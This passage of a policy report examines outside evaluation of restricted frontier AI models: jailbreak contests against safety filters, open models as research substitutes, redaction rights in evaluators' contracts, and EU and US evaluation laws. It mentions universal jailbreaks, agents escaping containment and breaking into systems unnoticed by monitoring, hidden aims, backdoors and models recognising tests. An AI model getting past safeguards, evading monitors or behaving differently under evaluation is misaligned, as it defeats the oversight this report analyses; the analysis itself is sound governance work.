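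That calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker one try at each, but people can pool their methods. Sharma and colleagues combined results within each contestant's attempts but not across contestants, and found that even the best contestant got fully detailed answers to no more than six of the ten questions. At the half-detail standard, even the hardest question had four successful reports, so the contestants together had answered all ten. Many of those answers may have been poor, for the reasons above, but Willison's objection has some force.

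Real attackers would find some things harder than the contestants did. They would have no grader to tell them when an answer was right, and Anthropic could update the filters or investigate suspicious accounts. But they could take longer than a week, and they would have no reason to stop at half the detail, which was enough for the full prize.

The contests also used a chat window and fixed questions, so their results are weak evidence about a model that works for hours as an agent. Most importantly for capability thresholds, a contest tests the filter and not the model behind it. If every contestant fails, outsiders still don't know whether the unfiltered model has reached CB-2 or has a hidden aim.

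### How much would a smaller pool miss?

People who favour narrow access can cite much of this evidence. Outside reports overlap heavily, and the most serious ones in the invited contest relied mainly on two techniques. Someone also had to read the 28 reports that Anthropic excluded as not applicable. But the contests were cheap. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the invited one, only about $20 per hour of attack, because most contestants earned little or nothing.

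How a developer selects participants also matters. If one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a developer that picks ten of them at random has a 3 percent chance of including that person. Picking by track record should work much better, and the experts who broke the two-stage version are a possible example. But a track record mostly shows who is good at attacks people already know about. A chemist or a hospital technician with an unusual idea might have no record. Schneier's complaint about giving Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations is similar.

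Safety is the best argument for limiting access to a small group, at least for the unfiltered model. Even AISI's specialist staff failed to contain their agents in July 2026, and an individual researcher would probably do worse. In biology, few people can judge whether an answer about a novel pathogen is correct, and even fewer could check it in a suitable laboratory. Giving the unfiltered model to hundreds more people would add a lot of risk and perhaps only a few competent checks.

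That argument doesn't extend to the filters. Contestants in the first two contests attacked filters protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than the ones Anthropic now restricts, and Anthropic didn't consider the answers to the invited group's questions hazardous in themselves. A developer can therefore let many people test its safeguards without giving them a dangerous model. Cunningham and colleagues expect results to carry over fairly well from one protected model to another, because the strength of the filters matters more than the model behind them. This is less certain for the final version of their filter, because its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mythos would need a new probe, which someone would have to test separately.

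The loss is therefore greatest when a developer offers no public version, as with Mythos Preview. Outsiders then can't attack the filters, come across odd behaviour in ordinary use, or try the model on a problem from their own field.

### Can open models stand in?

Researchers who can't use a restricted model can download the weights of an open one without asking permission. How well the open model substitutes depends partly on how far it lags behind the restricted one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's general index of ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

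Estimates for hacking are less settled. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened.

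Measuring the lag in months can also hide a big difference in ability. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both released before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a stronger open model, with the leading US models. On the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

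The delay matters most for decisions about a particular release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models stay six or seven months behind, the first comparable one would have arrived in October or November, about when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Outsiders could then have studied what a model of that strength can do, but only half a year after Anthropic had made its decision. This timing is optimistic, because AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the April jump.

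A few months' delay does little harm to research on general methods. Open models were enough for Che and colleagues' tampering experiments and Heidari and colleagues' work on test recognition. Neither team could have done its work through a public chat window. Open models can also be cheaper to study. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

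Researchers can also use open models to answer some questions about the world. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This shows software makers how little time they have to deliver a fix after publishing it. Restricted models with stronger hacking skills probably leave them even less.

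Other questions are about one model or one company, and researchers cannot answer them by studying a substitute. A hidden aim or a backdoor comes from a model's own training, so a clean result on GLM-5.3 is no evidence about Mythos. Testing a substitute also cannot confirm or refute a developer's judgement that its own model is below a threshold. Findings about safeguards transfer least, because a closed developer relies on classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which work only while it controls access to the model.

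Some behaviour falls in between because it may change as models become more capable. If test recognition became more common across a series of open models, researchers could predict more of it in a restricted model, but someone would have to check that model. An unaffiliated researcher could build a probe for test recognition on an open model and publish the code. A contracted evaluator could then adapt it to the restricted model, if the developer allowed white-box access and approved the software.

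## What may evaluators publish about a dangerous model?

A contracted evaluator who ran that probe on a restricted model might not be free to publish the result. Developers usually keep a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report. They can have good reasons to use it, but they can also use it to hide bad news.

### Four reasons to withhold a finding

A developer might withhold a finding because publishing it would help attackers, reveal a trade secret, disclose private or legally privileged data, or embarrass the developer. The first three reasons can justify a redaction, but embarrassment can't. Developers rarely have to admit to that motive, though, because an embarrassing finding often falls under one of the other reasons too.

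Suppose an agent breaks into a customer's database during a test and the developer's monitoring misses it. The transcript contains a working attack, the customer's records and the design of the monitoring system. The developer could honestly cite each of these as a reason to remove the whole transcript, but readers would then never learn that the monitoring had failed. The evaluator could instead leave out the transcript and report only that the monitoring missed a break-in, which would be of little use to an attacker. A good test of any redaction is therefore whether a less detailed account of the same fact would have been safe to publish.

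Some safety findings are harder to separate from valuable details of a model's design. If a model does part of its reasoning outside language, as The Information reported of OpenAI's Astra, that affects how far outsiders can trust its written reasoning. An evaluator would struggle to explain this fully without revealing that the model reasons this way. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

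### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported on 13 October that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

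The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent some leaks, but staff would probably speak less freely about problems if a colleague were watching.

Both companies disputed parts of this account but left much of it undisputed. Anthropic objected only to applying the account to every case, and still reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources were anonymous and the talks were changing within days, so the account is better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what evaluators accepted.

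Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses. If "confidential" means anything the company hasn't published, the clause covers nearly everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model.

METR set out its own conditions on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If interviews were private, developers could not have another employee watch them.

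### The terms evaluators got

Anthropic announced its three tiers of evaluators the next day. In the first tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can dispute the redactions in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in that tier so far, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters.

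CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's redactions in the third tier cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors work for an authority with power over the bank. METR has no such power over Anthropic and can do little with a finding except publish it, so its right to publish matters more than a bank inspector's.

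As a first-tier evaluator, SecureBio has the weakest publication rights, even though it is checking one of Anthropic's most contested safety judgements, on chemical and biological weapons. There is a case for caution, because a careless report on weapons could do lasting harm. But Anthropic could also use a right to approve the whole report to block findings that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell why it had refused. SecureBio also has some experience with this work, having published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

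Apollo Research will publish two reports under its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it can also keep an employee's accurate account from being published if OpenAI doesn't confirm it and Apollo lacks the access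 to find other evidence.

The table compares these terms with the ones for METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which METR published in November. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier | Anything, because it must approve the report | – |
| Anthropic's second tier | Parts of the report | Its objections to the redactions |
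| Anthropic's third tier | Narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture | Its objections to the redactions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

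### METR's 100 pages on Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best example of what a broad redaction right does in practice. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down. These questions matter because a doubling in the pace of progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

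METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

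METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic kept the overall conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

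Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the assessment, explained the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The second ground applies the argument about attackers to rival developers. It is plausible, because if some methods can double the speed of AI research, publishing them would help everyone use them. But the more AI speeds up research, the stronger this reason for withholding the methods becomes, so the public may get less evidence as it has more reason to want it.

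Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its redaction right to suppress the main finding, even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for slower progress two months earlier. But the finding is a poor test of how Anthropic treats bad news, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. A better test is the critical review in May, which METR was able to publish even though it had no obvious upside for Anthropic.

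The third tier's narrower terms might not have allowed so many redactions, because the causes of a research speed-up are neither customer data nor legal advice, and only some are likely to involve model architecture. But the public descriptions of the categories are loose enough that Anthropic might have been able to justify more redactions. McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluations, so its redactions did not break the promise Anthropic made in October.

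### What readers can still check

METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's test scores are rising is the easiest part to examine. Its main figure is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can see that the result depends on judgement, even if they can't repeat the whole analysis.

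They can repeat the part that uses public models. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. So only Anthropic can produce the data that best distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

Anthropic did let METR publish some details that companies usually keep secret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the public version mentions three unreleased models under substitute codenames and gives the months when their training ended, the latest being September and October. It also includes informal staff polls in which users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they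 had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

A 12-fold gain in personal productivity is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the company's progress. People may overestimate their gains, or they may be doing more of the tasks that matter least. Internal data on what the extra work achieved could help decide between these explanations, but readers can't see all the data METR used.

METR acknowledges this problem in the German text on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than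 was ideal.

This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another team of experts might reach a different conclusion from the same 100 pages. If the hidden evidence clearly supported one conclusion, readers would lose little by trusting a competent evaluator's summary. The published version is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but readers have little more than METR's opinion on what caused the speed-up and whether it will continue.

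### Two versions of one Risk Report

A developer can also mislead readers with a public summary even if every sentence in it is defensible. On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after reading both the public and private versions.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also said it had become less confident in this judgement, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models, as Benzinga (2026) reported in August.

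*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below the threshold of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

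Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader who knew about the threshold would have treated "below two" and "plausibly above two" very differently. The private sentence seems unlikely to have helped an attacker or a rival more than the public one. Anthropic may have left it out to avoid embarrassment or through careless editing. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic allowed that criticism to be published, but it appeared almost three months after the original report.

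Rules on redaction may not catch this kind of omission, because they usually apply to removed passages. When METR updated its review of the February Risk Report, Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that material out. For its earlier review of the 2025 sabotage report, METR had seen drafts with and without redactions. An evaluator who compares the two versions can spot a misleading summary as well as an unjustified redaction.

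### How OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face report

METR's *Featured Research* dates the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach to 26 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research wrote the report after visiting OpenAI, which redacted non-public information from it. The two groups also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. According to Reuters, they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

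On that account, the Hugging Face report lost much less evidence that mattered than the November assessment did. One likely reason is that the report described what some agents did in July, which reveals less about how to build a better model than the assessment's explanation of why research has sped up. The comparison therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic.

The edits to emphasis and tone are harder to assess. Feedback from a company can correct mistakes and make a report fairer, but it can also make a serious failure sound routine without removing any facts. The investigators had admitted that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders. Readers could judge these edits if they could see what had changed. METR did something similar in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and published both reviews with an appendix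 on how they differed (METR, 2026).

OpenAI also affected the report through the data it supplied. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Evaluators can't publish evidence they never received, and they may not always notice that something is missing.

### Findings about weapons and hacking

Government institutes have less commercial reason than developers to hide a bad result, but they have their own reasons for secrecy and depend on political approval. AISI publishes results on closed American models such as Mythos Preview. CAISI reportedly has orders to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. It later published an assessment of Kimi K3, but that model is open, so the assessment doesn't show what CAISI may publish about a closed American model.

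AISI's work suggests a way to report on dangerous abilities safely. AISI published the number of times Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack. Readers can learn a good deal about the danger from that number, and it contains nothing an attacker could copy. An evaluator can usually publish a result like this with a description of how it ran the test, but the exploits, prompts and correct answers need protection.

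Developers often publish too little about their methods, particularly in biology. Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests in developers' model cards and found that only the benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark, had clearly interpretable results. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Developers published too little about the other tests for readers to tell what the results meant.

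Some of the missing information would be safe to publish, such as the number of experts Anthropic consulted about Mythos 5.1. A marking scheme for a question about making a pathogen more dangerous might help someone make a weapon, so only cleared reviewers should see it.

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws now calls for a longer wait, because releasing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, as Epoch's Firefox experiment showed. An evaluator should therefore withhold its own exploit until most users have installed the update.

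### Limiting the redaction right

One remedy is to let a developer redact only information in fixed categories. This works well for customer records and legal advice, which rarely matter to a safety conclusion and are fairly easy to recognise. It works less well for model architecture, because a design choice can affect how easy the model is to monitor. The accounts of Anthropic's third tier also list no category for information that would help attackers. METR would presumably leave out a weapon recipe without being told to, but a clear category for such material would stop a developer from stretching another category to cover it.

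Requiring evaluators to disclose redactions is easier, and METR's practice shows that such disclosures can be informative. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR prepared its pilot report on internal AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the pilot report. METR stated in the pilot report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything else important to its conclusions. In November it said almost the opposite. Readers who compare the two statements know to trust the published evidence more in the pilot report. Disclosure also draws unwelcome attention to the developer. Brinsa, for example, put the redactions in his headline. But disclosure doesn't tell readers what the missing evidence was.

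A full report to a regulator would let someone other than the developer and its evaluator see that evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR had made a broader proposal in 2025, with different levels of disclosure to governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. Confidential reporting protects trade secrets from rivals if the recipient can keep the report confidential. It doesn't help the public if officials ignore the report or have political reasons to keep quiet about it.

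A second evaluator could also read the full version and publish a short statement on whether it agrees. This would be especially useful for the November assessment, where METR's team disagreed about the evidence. Reading the full version would take far less time than repeating the investigation, but the second evaluator would also need to be independent of Anthropic.

Every extra reader is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it only by a codename. METR reports that attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, but it believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator or second evaluator would need protections at least as strong as METR's, or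 have to read the report on the developer's premises.

Delayed publication suits trade secrets best, because they lose value as rivals catch up. A developer could agree to release redacted evidence after a year unless it can show that the evidence is still dangerous. But a delay can also make a warning useless. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, a six-month delay covers more than 11 months of progress at the earlier pace. An evaluator should therefore publish its conclusion immediately and hold back only the sensitive evidence. Anthropic allowed publication of the conclusion in November. McCandlish wrote that the company was still weighing the redactions, but he gave no date for releasing the missing evidence.

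## Which laws require outside evaluation, and does it grow with risk?

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, and Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, because those companies agreed. A law can give outsiders access without a company's consent. Among the main European and American measures, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority force a developer to provide access to a model. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, and the other US measures rely on disclosure or voluntary participation.

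### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act has a class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are versatile models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

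The class therefore depends on ability, with computing power as a proxy. Measured ability can override the proxy in either direction. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing what its model can do. The Commission can also add a model that used less computing power.

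The stand-in also gets less accurate over time. The experts who led drafting of the EU's rules for this class assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the best. The Commission can change the threshold.

A developer in this class must evaluate its model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. *Article 55*, as reproduced on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, doesn't mention an outside evaluator. The requirement to use one comes from the EU's code of practice.

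### What signing the Code commits a developer to

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to meet their duties under the Act either way. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are enough, since the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation, but it would risk a fine if the Commission disagreed.

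Under the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk before its developer puts it on the EU market, unless an exception applies. Four risks always count as systemic: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. The drafters discussed dropping external evaluation but kept it in the final version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025).

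Evaluators must get "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes a helpful-only version, its written reasoning, output probabilities, activations and gradients. Evaluators must also get relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering support. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

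How much access the Code requires depends largely on how the words "adequate", "appropriate" and "example" are read. A developer that gave an evaluator five days of access through a chat window wouldn't automatically break the Code, but it would have to argue that this was enough for the risk in question. The developer must also consider whether deeper access would endanger the model's security, which is a legitimate concern but gives a reluctant developer another argument for shallow access.

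Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. They can't depend on the developer for money, operations or management. The developer still chooses them, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### The two exceptions

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The new model must then pass three tests:

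1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability. The developer may ignore small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This exception makes the duty depend on measured danger. If a new model is clearly better at helping with weapons than its predecessor, the exception doesn't apply and outsiders must test the model for that risk. They don't have to spend time on a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed.

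Because the developer runs the benchmarks, a model that scored below its true ability could qualify for the exception, and no outside evaluator would be there to notice. Small increases could also add up. If ten successive versions each scored one point higher on a weapons test than the one before, and each served as the reference for the next, the last would be nine points above the first. The developer is supposed to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, so the AI Office would have grounds to object if it compared the last version with the first.

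The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can go ahead without an outside evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office should ask who applied and on what terms, because a developer could fail to find anyone by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

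### Access after release and the right to publish

Developers also have to give independent evaluators free access after a model's release, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Evaluators must get access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish the criteria they use to judge applications, and they can admit fewer people to the version with the fewest safeguards than to the public one.

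A developer can't sue these evaluators or close their accounts over their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It can normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 business days after learning of it, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they cover only evaluators the developer has accepted.

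The AI Office gets much more information than the public. It receives a report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report must describe what access the outside evaluators had and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The public gets a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

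The Code protects evaluators' control over publishing their findings, but only as far as their existing confidentiality agreements allow. So a developer could follow the Code and still have a broad right to redact, like Anthropic's in the November assessment. Under the Code, though, an official with the developer's unredacted report could check whether the public summary was misleading.

### The Commission's own power to evaluate

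Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer chose. It can do this if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

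The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand access to source code, weights and the servers that run the model, and can inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's employees have. OpenAI and Anthropic offered evaluators similar access that autumn on negotiated terms, whereas the Commission can set its own terms and deadline.

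The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, if necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. A developer that could see the test questions might learn what the evaluators suspected, or adjust the model to pass.

When judging whether experts are independent, the Commission must consider their ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This may be a problem for METR and Apollo, which have the most experience but also recent agreements with developers, though the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. Developers can submit reasoned objections to an expert but can't veto the choice.

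The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is one of the grounds for a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence that the developer broke the Act.

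The Commission may do all of this but doesn't have to. The scientific panel that advises it can send an alert about a dangerous model, but no level of danger automatically triggers an evaluation. The detailed rules protect business secrets and don't require the Commission to publish its findings.

### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both cover frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report on each new model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Larger developers have heavier duties. California defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois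 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

A large developer in California must disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but it can lawfully report that they took no part. The disclosure may still put some pressure on companies, because customers and journalists can compare their answers, but it gives evaluators no rights.

Two other California bills dealt more directly with outside examiners. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and that certified developers get a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither had created an audit requirement in California by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the state laws.

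Developers might seek certification without being compelled to, since the legal defence would be valuable. But if several bodies competed for developers' business, the most lenient might attract the most. A register wouldn't prevent that, but it would let the state see who was doing the audits.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois' SB 315 is very similar to the California and New York laws apart from its audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

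The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Auditors must be competent and go through screening for conflicts of interest. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, adds that they can have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results.

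This is an audit of the company more than of its models. An auditor could establish that a developer ran the tests it had promised, but might never query the model to check the results. The audit also doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. A company with $600 million in revenue and a mediocre frontier model needs one, while a well-funded start-up with a far more dangerous model and no revenue doesn't. Revenue does show who can afford an audit, which is a reason to use it to decide who pays, but not to decide which models need the closest scrutiny.

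The penalties are small compared with the EU's. Carahsoft lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so an evaluator couldn't sue a developer for refusing access.

All three state laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). As open models improve, some of what a closed model can explain may therefore stop counting as a catastrophic risk, even if the closed model hasn't changed.

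### Federal measures depend on volunteers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order requires a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and tells the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Its trigger is the closest of any American measure to a capability threshold, because it doesn't depend on size or revenue.

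A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The draft order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 business days, close to the EU Code's example, but the order's figure is a maximum while the Code's is a suggested minimum.

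The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government had finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August and was discussing the next steps. Developers could also keep working with CAISI, whose existing voluntary agreements cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

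The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the order's substantial procedures, including the benchmarks and the review period. The government also helps choose which partners get a covered model early, and few companies would want a dispute with it just before a release. But a developer that refuses faces no penalty under the order, and the public may not learn that it refused.

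On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds little to what the companies had already promised unless the auditors get good access and publish their findings.

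### The UK has an institute but no statute

AISI has tested more restricted models than most outsiders have, but it has no legal right to access any of them. The chairs of the EU drafting group cited it as an example to follow in recruiting experts and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The UK government listed no frontier AI bill in its update of 7 September 2026. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

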